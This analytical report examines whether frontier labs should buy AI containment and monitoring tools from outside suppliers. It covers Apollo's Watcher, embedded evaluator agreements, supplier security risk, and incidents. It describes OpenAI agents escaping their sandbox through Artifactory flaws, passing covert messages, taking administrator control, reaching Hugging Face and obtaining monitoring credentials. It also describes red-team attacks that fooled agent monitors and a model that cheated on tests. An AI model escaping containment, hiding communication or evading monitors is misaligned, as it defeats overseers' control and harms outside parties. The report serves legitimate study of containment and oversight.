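By default, Watcher uses an OpenAI model for the first check and an Anthropic model for the final decision. Either lab would therefore be paying Apollo mainly for its instructions, thresholds and research, and for the software that connects them. Apollo has also published its list of threats and much of its scoring guide, which helps customers judge the product but also helps a lab build something similar.

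### Profit and drift

Some critics worry that monitoring products mainly make AI more profitable to deploy. A company that distrusts coding agents may use many more of them once a monitor can block their worst mistakes, and the extra revenue helps labs develop more powerful models. Defenders reply that monitors are unlikely to advance the most capable models, because hundreds of lab employees already work on those full-time. Some defenders welcome the commercial effect, because safety work that makes AI more useful can attract funding without regulation.

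The objection applies equally to tools that labs build themselves. Anthropic's sandbox, for example, let Claude Code work with far fewer interruptions, which made the product more useful as well as safer. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that safety products slow dangerous development, but not a reason for a lab to prefer its own product to a supplier's.

Hobbhahn takes seriously the danger that a safety company will drift from its original purpose. It might start by selling safety evaluations to labs, he writes, and then find that they pay more for capability tests and for practice tasks to train their models on. Or it might find too few labs to support it and turn to ordinary businesses. He gave a similar warning years earlier in a comment on Ho's essay. He worries most that founders can defend each of these steps as a way to grow now and do more for safety later.

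Critics of safety startups often cite Anthropic, which began as a safety company and now trains frontier models. The example shows why Kran and Vaidheeswaran want startups that do not compete with labs, though one case does not establish a pattern. Mawby and Landes accept that many startups will change direction, but reply that nonprofits also have distorting incentives, such as the need to please grant-makers, and that changing direction is often good if the original idea was poor. That may be true for the startup, but a lab that had built its procedures around the original product would be left with a supplier focused on something else.

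Apollo has tried to guard against drift through its board. One of the three seats belongs to a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. Apollo gave the seat to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and plans to add a second mission director when the board grows to six. Mission directors would hold a third of the seats at either size, so the other directors could outvote them unless other rules prevented it. Apollo says it is still working on further safeguards.

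A supplier may also close. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, an essay that encourages people to found such companies, predicts that "most will fail". Investors can accept that if a few companies succeed, but a lab usually depends on one supplier for a particular tool and would have to replace the tool or maintain it itself if that supplier closed.

### What would count as success

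The clearest evidence for buying would be a named product that a frontier lab routinely uses, with a measured effect on security or containment. Seldon Labs reports that companies from its first programme closed contracts with labs such as xAI and Anthropic, but it does not say what the labs bought or whether the products worked. The contracts therefore show some demand but little about the products.

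Anthropic and OpenAI have each brought in Apollo to test monitors that they had built themselves. In a pilot with Anthropic, Apollo attacked auto mode, the monitor that decides which of Claude Code's actions to allow. In another with OpenAI in September 2026, it attacked the equivalent system for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. According to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*, the company is helping OpenAI fix the weaknesses it found and will now concentrate on embedded evaluations, which assess monitoring systems more broadly. Apollo's list of monitoring publications includes both pilots but no account of a lab using Watcher.

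A lab could measure what an outside monitor adds by running it beside its own on the same agent activity and counting the serious failures that only the outside monitor caught. Anthropic says auto mode misses about 17% of the overeager actions it should stop, and Watcher missed about 7% of serious failures in Apollo's tests. The tests were different, but if both rates held for the same set of actions, the two monitors together would miss only about 1.2% with independent mistakes, or 7% if auto mode also missed every failure that Watcher missed. Watcher's final check uses a Claude model by default, so at Anthropic the two monitors might well share some blind spots. The lab would also have to count the harmless actions the outside monitor blocked and the staff time it took. Apollo admits that buyers find it hard to put a value on the harm a monitor prevents.

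## How much a supplier must be allowed to see

To try out an outside monitoring product, a lab has to let it read records of what the lab's agents do, and those records may show what an unreleased model is capable of. The lab and the supplier therefore have to agree on what the supplier may see before either can find out whether the product works. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outside assessors deeper access than before. But assessors stay for weeks or months, while a supplier wants its software to run in the lab for years.

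### What a security product can expose

| What the product reads | Why it needs it | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | To spot unusual behaviour | Which projects are running, and for how long |
| Source code | To find flaws and poisoned packages | Training methods, some only a few lines long |
| Cluster layout | To know which connections are normal | How many chips the lab has and where the weights sit |
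| Model outputs | To judge whether an agent is misbehaving | The research tasks that agents work on, and text a rival could train on |
| Unreleased capabilities | To set limits that will hold against the next model | How far ahead the lab is |

Even very thin logs can reveal the size of a training run. Suppose a product on the 12,500-server cluster from the earlier example reports to its maker only whether each server is busy. After 90 days, the maker would know that the lab had used about 216 million accelerator-hours. Assuming 400 trillion useful calculations per second on each accelerator, it could estimate the whole training run at about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish.

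A product can read all this without sending any of it to the supplier. The dispute is mostly about which data leave the lab and which of the supplier's staff are allowed in.

### What labs fear from suppliers

One fear is that the supplier's staff become insiders. An engineer who maintains a product in the training cluster may learn a training method while fixing a fault, and no contract can make that person forget it. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had the same worry about embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. The labs feared that these evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. One proposal was to have lab employees watch them as they worked.

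Labs also fear that a supplier will work for their competitors. Labs and evaluators discussed a rule that would stop people from working at another lab while embedded at one, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts and for cool-off periods. A similar rule for suppliers could be expensive. If each of the five labs in the earlier example insisted on a supplier with no other lab as a customer, each would pay $13 million a year for its monitor instead of $5 million, and building a narrower tool would be cheaper. A rule for individual engineers would cost less, because the supplier could keep separate teams and still share the code.

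Labs also have to consider a break-in at the supplier. Once logs are on a supplier's computers, the lab's egress controls no longer protect them, and an attacker might find records from several labs in one place. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, limits this risk. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. Anthropic took its own precaution during a recent review, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR understood that the codenames it received for unreleased models were different from those Anthropic used internally.

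Labs also restrict how their own staff handle sensitive information. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on such information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them said they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, such cases could make employees cautious about talking to any outsider, including a supplier's engineer who needs to know why a product keeps raising false alarms.

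The most sensitive information is often the most useful. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Suppliers face the same problem, because the best records for improving a containment tool would show an unreleased model trying to get around it, and a lab has strong reasons to keep those records private.

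### Ways to build with less access

A self-hosted product that sends nothing back keeps the logs inside the lab, but the lab's engineers have to run it, update it and diagnose its faults. The supplier can no longer use what it learns from attacks on one customer to protect the others. It also normally has no way of its own to notice misuse of the product, so it may be the last to learn that the product has failed. OpenAI, for example, ran its own copy of JFrog's package server, Artifactory. It found that agents had been leaving one another messages there since mid-May and had used a flaw in it to reach the internet by 26 May. OpenAI reported a vulnerability to JFrog on 6 July.

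In a source review, the supplier shows its code to the lab and learns nothing in return. This helps the lab check for back doors and hidden outside connections. The main drawback is the time it takes. At 300 lines an hour, one reviewer would need about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year, to read a product with 500,000 lines, and every update would need more work. Reviewers can also miss faults that come from how the lab sets up the product. For example, the agents built their first message board in Artifactory using shared credentials that OpenAI had given them to download packages. This did not depend on a flaw in JFrog's code.

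A supplier can instead send engineers to work in the lab's offices on the lab's devices, so that no data reach the supplier's computers. These engineers can find faults that outsiders would miss. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. But embedding engineers doesn't reduce fears about insiders, and it keeps skilled people at one customer. If the engineers cannot bring examples back to the supplier, their colleagues cannot use those examples to test the next version, and new faults may appear after the engineers have left.

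Synthetic logs are artificial records with the same format and rough statistics as real ones. They let a supplier develop a detector without seeing what the lab is working on. But someone who knows the real logs has to design them, and the more realistic they are, the more they reveal. They are also a poor guide to false alarms. If a detector raised none in 1 million synthetic events, the supplier could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3 per million, provided real events looked the same. At 10 million events a day, that could still mean up to about 30 false alarms a day. If the real cluster behaves differently, the test provides little evidence about the rate.

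Suppliers can test their products with open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of a lab's own agents. This protects the unreleased model completely and costs the supplier little beyond computing power. But open-weight models may lack the abilities and tendencies that make a frontier model hard to contain. An internal OpenAI research model accounted for most of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had trained it while agents could exchange messages through the Artifactory server, and after OpenAI restricted that server, agents running on the model found another way to exchange messages. An open-weight model would not have had that training, so a supplier testing with one might never have seen the behaviour.

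Realistic targets are also expensive for outsiders. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that a harder hacking benchmark would need unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty of them would cost $1–2 million. One frontier company answered that its model could find new flaws by itself, which suggests that a lab with a strong enough model may build such tests more cheaply than a supplier.

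A mock data centre copies the equipment and rules of a real one but contains none of the lab's secrets. According to a staff profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the SL5 team is prototyping mock data centres "in coordination with frontier AI labs". The Institute for Security and Technology lists engineers from labs' security teams among the SL5 task force's participants, so the labs can point out unrealistic features without showing anyone their own clusters. The task force wants US labs to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, and tested prototypes would save them some of that time.

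A small mock-up can miss rare faults. At the earlier price of $2 per accelerator-hour, 64 servers with eight accelerators each would cost about $25,000 a day, compared with $4.8 million for the full cluster. If a security product had a fault that crashed any given server once every 10,000 days, the supplier would see a crash on the 64 servers about once every five months, while the lab would see more than one a day across its 12,500 servers. Each of those crashes could halt the training run.

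### What labs opened up in 2026

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike to check its key findings and suggest changes to its technology, policies and procedures. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined the models' behaviour. Their planned two-day visit grew to six days over three trips, Reuters reported, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after pointing out gaps.

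There was far too much material for three people to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong or incomplete. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. The researchers stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said they had also weighed the risk that a harsh experience would discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. [Six days of reading is also far less than a supplier would need to fit a product to a cluster.]

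Labs have already shared secrets with METR. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies had said evaluators should be free to publish their findings, but people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both were seeking strict control over what the evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports.

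On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier, with similar publication rights and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors.

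OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce on 16 November. It offers resources including source code, unreleased versions of models, training data and monitoring systems (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), but each assessor gets only what OpenAI agrees its task requires. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms do not fulfil Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

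| Assessor and lab | Access | Main limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company hardware, office space and internal systems | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Reuters |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run in the first phase | Mowshowitz |
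| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property | Mowshowitz; Mother Jones |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | OpenAI approves the team, which cannot publish results on internal-only models | Transluce |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals with Goodfire's own platform | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Mowshowitz |

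Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages. Reading staff conversations helps an outsider learn what official documents omit. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

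The most substantial result published by the start of December came from Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the details could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He also said the work had begun well before the September promise and was separate from it.

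The private evidence informed METR's judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. At OpenAI, the new programme was only beginning, and Transluce's team was due to start in early December.

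### Less time for other testers

In July 2026, before these promises, some testers told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often had to share one connection, with a cap on how many requests they could send. A tester who went from two weeks alone on such a connection to three days shared equally with three others could send about 95% fewer requests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, linked the short windows to access being voluntary, which means testers have to stay on good terms with the labs.

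The testers' complaints are consistent with the new agreements, because a lab can give a few embedded teams deep access while giving everyone else less time. More time before release would not solve the whole problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A supplier that can test its product only against a finished model would have the same difficulty.

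### Why access for assessors may not extend to suppliers

An assessor mostly reads records, runs experiments and writes a report, whereas a containment product has to stay in place, receive updates and often be able to block connections or stop programs. Anthropic can take back METR's laptops when an assessment ends, but removing a product that the cluster depends on could take months of work. Unlike a supplier, an assessor can also offer a public judgement from someone who does not sell the lab its safeguards.

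That independence may even make it harder for a company to both assess a lab and sell it containment tools. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other major business with the lab. Anthropic has nevertheless chosen the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly and already works with in a joint business group. Under the letter's rule, a small company that won a large contract for a containment tool would probably have to give up assessing that customer.

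Goodfire comes closest to acting as a product supplier. It will use its own platform inside OpenAI to monitor and debug training runs, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. Transluce may also use some of its own tools on the models. These agreements show that OpenAI will allow outside software to be used on unreleased models under some conditions, but not that it would keep such software in place permanently or rely on it to contain an agent.

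### What would settle the matter

The best evidence that suppliers can build containment tools without access to any frontier model would be a tool built that way that a lab then adopted with little change. The isolation software gVisor comes close, but Anthropic still had to write the parts specific to its agents. The tool would also have to withstand the lab's strongest unreleased model, because labs can adopt tools that fail to contain their agents. OpenAI adopted Artifactory, and its agents got through it.

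A lab and a supplier could test how much access the supplier needs while revealing little to each other. The supplier would finish a version of its product using open-weight models and a mock data centre, and the lab would install it on its own machines. After three months, the lab would report how many hours its engineers had spent changing the product and how many faults they had found. It would also describe each fault in general terms so that the supplier could try to reproduce it outside the lab. If the supplier could reproduce, say, 34 out of 40 faults, better mock-ups would remove most of the need for access. If it could reproduce only six, the lab would have good reason to give the supplier's engineers access or to build the tool itself.

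## Whether a supplier's software removes more risk than it adds

Installing a security product gives attackers another target. The product may stop many break-ins but still cause one if an intruder gets into the supplier's systems or exploits an unknown flaw in the product. Before buying, a lab therefore has to ask whether the product will prevent more compromises than it causes, and whether a tool written in-house would do better.

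### Why attackers target security software

Security software often needs more power over a computer than the programs it protects. Endpoint detection software has to see every program that starts and be able to stop it, so it usually runs with the highest privileges on the machine. An attacker who takes control of the detection software gets those privileges and can also turn off its alerts.

The software also updates itself regularly to detect new attacks. Customers' machines usually install the updates without checking them, so an attacker who controls the supplier's update system can send malicious code to every customer at once. The supplier's own mistakes spread the same way. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

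Attackers have hidden back doors in both commercial and free software. In 2020 investigators found that spies had put one in updates from SolarWinds, which sells network-management software. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, though the spies then broke into only a small fraction of them. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer investigated why logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and found a back door in xz, a free compression tool that most versions of Linux include. Whoever planted it had spent more than two years helping to maintain the project.

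A product that several labs share is an especially valuable target. Suppose five labs use the same product and each has a 3% chance a year of being compromised through it. One break-in at the supplier could compromise all five. If each lab had its own tool with the same 3% risk, and the tools failed independently, all five labs would be compromised in the same year about once in 40 million years. Each lab faces a 3% risk either way, so it has little reason of its own to consider the shared danger.

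### A simple test

Suppose a lab has a 10% chance of a serious compromise each year without a supplier's product. With the product, the chance of a compromise by any other route falls to 6%, but there is a 3% chance of a compromise through the product itself. The chance of avoiding both is 0.94 × 0.97, or about 91.2%, so the product lowers the lab's total risk from 10% to about 8.8%.

| Chance that the product is the way in | Total yearly risk | Effect of buying |
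|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% | Helps |
| 1% | 6.9% | Helps |
| 3% | 8.8% | Helps |
| 4.3% | 10.0% | Breaks even |
| 5% | 10.7% | Harms |

The multiplication assumes that the two kinds of compromise are independent. If they never happened in the same year, the lab would add the risks, which gives 9% instead of 8.8% and a break-even point of 4%. If they tended to happen together, perhaps because one determined attacker tries every route, the total would be lower. With risks this small, the assumption usually matters less than the estimates, which labs do not publish.

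The 10% should be the risk under the lab's best alternative, which is not always going without a product. An in-house tool that cut the ordinary risk only to 7% would still beat the product in the 3% row if the chance of attackers getting in through the tool itself was below about 2%. The test also treats all compromises as equally bad. A supplier that holds only customers' email addresses cannot lose the model weights, so a lab would do better to run the test separately for weights, containment and customer data.

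### Who was responsible for the Artifactory failure?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, JFrog's package server. OpenAI was relying on the server as part of the boundary around its sandboxes, although Artifactory is not a security product.

JFrog was responsible for the flaws, and OpenAI for how it set up the server, including the shared credentials that the agents used for their first message board. OpenAI says that many research workloads had the same credential by design, and that this credential also helped agents gain administrator control of the server in June. When OpenAI rebuilt the server in July, it removed the shared credential from new workloads.

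The setting for anonymous access may also have mattered. The release notes in JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* warn that an attacker could combine several of the flaws into a critical attack if the customer allows anonymous access, which is off by default. OpenAI's report mentions parts of its server that agents could read anonymously, but it does not explain how OpenAI had configured this setting.

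OpenAI also missed chances to stop the agents. Around 26 May an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research environment. On-call staff traced it to a hacking evaluation in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines, but they advised that the evaluation could continue. Agents had gained administrator control on 26 June and kept it until the server failed under load on 4 July.

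| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and the evaluation continues |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers the takeover and shuts the server down |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw to JFrog and brings a rebuilt server online |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through a different flaw |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face break-in and cuts their access to Artifactory |
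| 27 July | JFrog publishes its first 13 advisories |

Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had solved the problem in early July. The leaders of incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant. A package server without these flaws might have contained the agents, but it would not have changed the decision on 27 June. If OpenAI had stopped the evaluation and inspected the server that day, it could have found the takeover eight days earlier.

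Artifactory probably reduced the risk compared with an open connection to public package sites, which agents could have used to get out without finding any flaw, but it added risk compared with having no connection at all. After 20 July, OpenAI first blocked all outbound access from these sandboxes and later removed Artifactory from them.

### Why the counts and dates differ

Reports of the incident mention between one and 13 flaws. OpenAI (2026) said in July that its models had reached the internet through a single zero-day, a flaw unknown to the supplier. It added that the models had identified other Artifactory flaws during its review, and that it had reported them. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) followed this account.

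F5's *JFrog Patches Artifactory Zero-Days After OpenAI Models Escape Sandbox* and the blog ToolsLib (2026) counted eight flaws, while the OECD's *AI Models Discover Critical Software Vulnerabilities, Raising Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) counted nine. JFrog's security advisories explain most of the difference. JFrog published 13 on 27 July, nine for flaws it fixed in that day's release, version 7.161.15, and four for flaws it had fixed in earlier versions. It is not clear why some sources counted only eight.

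None of these numbers is a count of the flaws the agents used. it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* found that at least three of the July advisories credit OpenAI researchers, and that one of those three belongs to the group JFrog had fixed in earlier versions. OpenAI's July statement mentioned a single zero-day, but its full report in August described several flaws that agents had used between May and July. JFrog did not publish an advisory for one of them until 12 August.

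It-daily also noted that JFrog had not disclosed which version OpenAI was running, so nobody outside the two companies can check whether it was an old one. This affects how to divide the blame, because an ordinary upgrade from an old version might have removed some of the flaws.

The dates differ because writers count from different events. Forlini dates the start of the attack to 9 July. According to OpenAI's later account, agents first used Artifactory to reach the internet on 26 May, did so again on 8 July after the rebuild, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

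### JFrog's case for repair speed

In *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), JFrog replied that customers should judge suppliers by how fast they repair flaws. The company argues that AI models now find flaws no human had found, and that defenders can use the same ability if suppliers react immediately. It says a supplier that waits weeks after a report helps attackers. JFrog updates its cloud customers' systems itself, but customers who run their own copies have to install each fix themselves.

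Events a month later supported JFrog's argument. On 28 August it disclosed a critical flaw in Artifactory and released a fix. By 2 September the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). A customer that ran its own copy and updated it monthly could have been exposed for weeks.

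But in July, fast repair did not contain the agents. JFrog says OpenAI was running "a fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event. OpenAI's rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and agents used it to reach an outside website about 47 hours later. If JFrog means the repair in early July, the system can have been fully patched only against known flaws. On 21 July OpenAI was still working with JFrog on a patch. JFrog released a fix on 12 August, 34 days after agents had begun to use the flaw it fixed.

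A supplier can repair a flaw only after somebody reports it. When a lab's own agents discover the flaw, they can use it before any person knows it exists, so even a repair within an hour would come too late for that lab. Fast repairs do more to protect the supplier's other customers, who can install the fix before attackers find the same flaw. A lab that uses its most capable models to test a product would often be the first victim and should plan for that.

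Frequent fixes also take up the customer's time. JFrog published advisories on four dates between 27 July and 28 August. If a product inside the training cluster needed four urgent updates over a similar period, and each stopped the cluster for an hour, the lost computing time would cost about $800,000 at the prices in the earlier example. A lab might postpone some of the updates. JFrog's cloud service would remove most of the work of updating, but the lab's sandboxes would then have to contact a server outside the lab, and the supplier could see which packages the lab uses.

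### OpenAI's hardening plan

OpenAI's plan is mainly to limit the damage when a component fails. Its new research architecture is designed on the assumption that an attacker or agent may take over any workload, supporting service or machine, including through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk workloads can still reach, so that none of them is easier to escape through than the sandbox itself.

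High-risk workloads are no longer allowed to connect to the internet, either directly or through another system. They can get outside material only from a service that holds saved copies. Gateways and separate firewalls enforce the rule, and further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. These restrictions matter because the agents in July also had no direct internet connection, but got out through a service that had one.

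The plan also deals with the missed alerts. OpenAI is adding sensors on individual machines, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automatic probes that check whether the controls still work. It is also building a tool to halt all evaluations of a given type at once. New rules will define who may pause the work and which behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get around another company's security controls. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI built that system and made this judgement in hindsight, after studying the incident in detail.

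Good containment around a product can make an imperfect supplier acceptable. The product with a 5% chance of being the way in made the lab less safe. If a second, independent layer stopped four out of five of those break-ins, the 5% would fall to 1% and the total risk would fall from 10.7% to 6.9%. The lab would then be safer with the product than without it, although it would have to pay for the second layer.

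The benefit depends on the layers being independent, and OpenAI's were not fully independent in July. On 19 July, agents gained access to 956 secrets in a central store, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. The report doesn't say that agents disabled the sensors. But if one break-in can expose credentials for both the containment boundary and the monitoring tool, the lab has fewer independent layers than it planned. A buyer can reduce the problem by keeping each product's credentials separate, whoever made the product.

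### Other supplier compromises

The best-documented data theft from a frontier lab's supplier happened at Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used to study activity on its developer website. It began with a fraudulent text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025). The attacker exported users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, account numbers and browser details. OpenAI reported in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) that the attacker obtained no chats, passwords, payment details or access keys.

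Mixpanel says it discovered the attack on 8 November 2025, while OpenAI gives the date as 9 November. OpenAI received the stolen dataset on 25 November and told the public the next day. It first described the victims as users of its developer service, then added in December that they included a limited number of ChatGPT users. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its suppliers and raised its requirements for all of them.

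The Mixpanel breach did not threaten OpenAI's model weights, and OpenAI could drop the product quickly because little depended on it, but it still had to wait more than two weeks to see which data the attacker had taken. Often the easiest way to reduce supplier risk is to give the supplier less data. If OpenAI had sent Mixpanel random user numbers instead of names and addresses, the attacker would have had much less to steal.

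Attackers also reach companies through free packages, and a lab that checks only its commercial suppliers would miss these attacks. In spring 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs use models from many AI companies. Within a week, attackers also compromised Axios, a JavaScript package. The two packages had hundreds of millions of weekly downloads between them, according to a summary on daily.dev, which lists no frontier lab among the victims. The attackers used stolen credentials from automated build systems and the accounts of maintainers, the people who look after a package.

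In May 2026, an attack through TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, reportedly reached OpenAI. Tech Jacks Solutions quotes OpenAI as saying the attackers accessed a "limited subset of source code", but doesn't say how much. If the report is right, the attack reached material more sensitive than Mixpanel's data, even though OpenAI hadn't bought the package from a supplier.

Labs can also endanger their suppliers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was its customer. In the same incident, agents took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, but they did not breach Modal's own platform. A small supplier that lets a frontier lab test its product with advanced models may want a contract that covers damage the lab causes to the supplier.

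### Would an in-house tool have fewer flaws?

A lab that writes its own tool removes the supplier's update system and staff as ways for an attacker to get in, but the code can still have flaws, and fewer people will look for them. JFrog has many customers and a public process for reporting faults, while an internal tool may have only the people who wrote it and an occasional outside tester. An outsider found the flaw in Anthropic's own filter for Cowork.

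In OpenAI's incident, a service under the company's own control also let agents do things the company had not intended. The service, WebCache, let some workloads get internet content under OpenAI's central controls. On 26 May, agents used it to write to Hugging Face with other people's exposed credentials and set up a relay there. OpenAI calls WebCache its own but does not say who wrote the software.

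Artifactory's record shows that wide use may reveal little about a product's flaws. JFrog published only one advisory in the nearly two years before 27 July 2026, then 43 in less than five weeks. Most of these flaws probably existed before that summer and were found because people and models had started looking much harder. JFrog estimates the effort behind the OpenAI incident at 3 million GPU hours, which would cost about $6 million at $2 an hour, though only part of that effort went into attacking Artifactory. An in-house tool that had never been searched as hard might contain just as many flaws without anyone knowing.

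Secrecy gives a lab's in-house tool some protection, because criminals can't obtain a copy and study it for months as they can with a commercial product. This protection is weaker against the lab's own agents, which already run next to the tool. OpenAI concluded from the incident that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code.

The better argument for writing a tool in-house is that it can be much smaller. Artifactory handles dozens of package formats, and at least ten of the 43 advisories concern one particular format. A lab whose agents need only two or three formats could write a simple server that delivers approved packages and accepts no uploads. This would remove whole groups of possible flaws, along with the agents' easiest place to leave messages. The lab might get some of the same benefit by turning off the features it does not need in a commercial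 product, if the supplier allows it.

### Comparing incident rates

Nobody has published the figures needed to choose between buying tools and building them. Counts of known flaws are a poor substitute because they rise when people search harder, as happened at JFrog. An internal tool may have no published flaws because it is very safe or because nobody has examined it.

For each component, labs would need to record whether it was a commercial product, free software or their own code, how long it had been in use, how often it became the way in, and how much damage each incident did. Many incidents would have more than one cause. The Artifactory case would count against JFrog's commercial product, but also against OpenAI's shared credentials and its response to an alert. Recording only one cause would make either JFrog or OpenAI look better than it should.

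Serious incidents are so rare that one lab could not collect enough of them to compare commercial products with internal tools. Researchers would need about 1,500 component-years of data on each kind (one component in use for one year is one component-year) to tell a yearly incident rate of 3% from one of 5% with reasonable confidence. Five labs that each tracked 100 commercial products and 100 internal tools could gather that in three years. They could send their records to a neutral body that published only the totals, since few labs would want rivals or attackers to see which of their tools had failed.

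## What happened when several labs relied on one testing firm

Irregular, an outside firm, ran hacking tests for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. From April 2026, models from all four labs entered the systems of real organisations during these tests. The test machines should have been offline but had internet access, and nobody noticed until July. These models used a connection that was already open, whereas the OpenAI agents that got past Artifactory had needed unknown flaws to do so.

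### What Irregular supplied

Irregular builds simulated company networks, gives a model an objective inside them and measures how far it gets. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes a proprietary set of realistic attack scenarios that the firm wrote because models had begun to pass the hardest existing tests. Labs can use the results to help decide whether a model is safe to release. In an earlier evaluation for OpenAI, Irregular concluded that o3 and o4-mini did not pose a significant risk as hacking tools.

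Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives two reasons for using outside testers. The testers offer more varied scenarios than Anthropic could build alone, and they provide an independent view of its models.

A firm that tests many labs' models can also compare them. In October 2026 Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on 13 attack scenarios. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model completed three of the scenarios at least once, and its results followed a progression that Irregular had seen in closed models since December 2025. A lab would struggle to make this comparison itself, because it cannot test its rivals' models before release or with their safeguards switched off.

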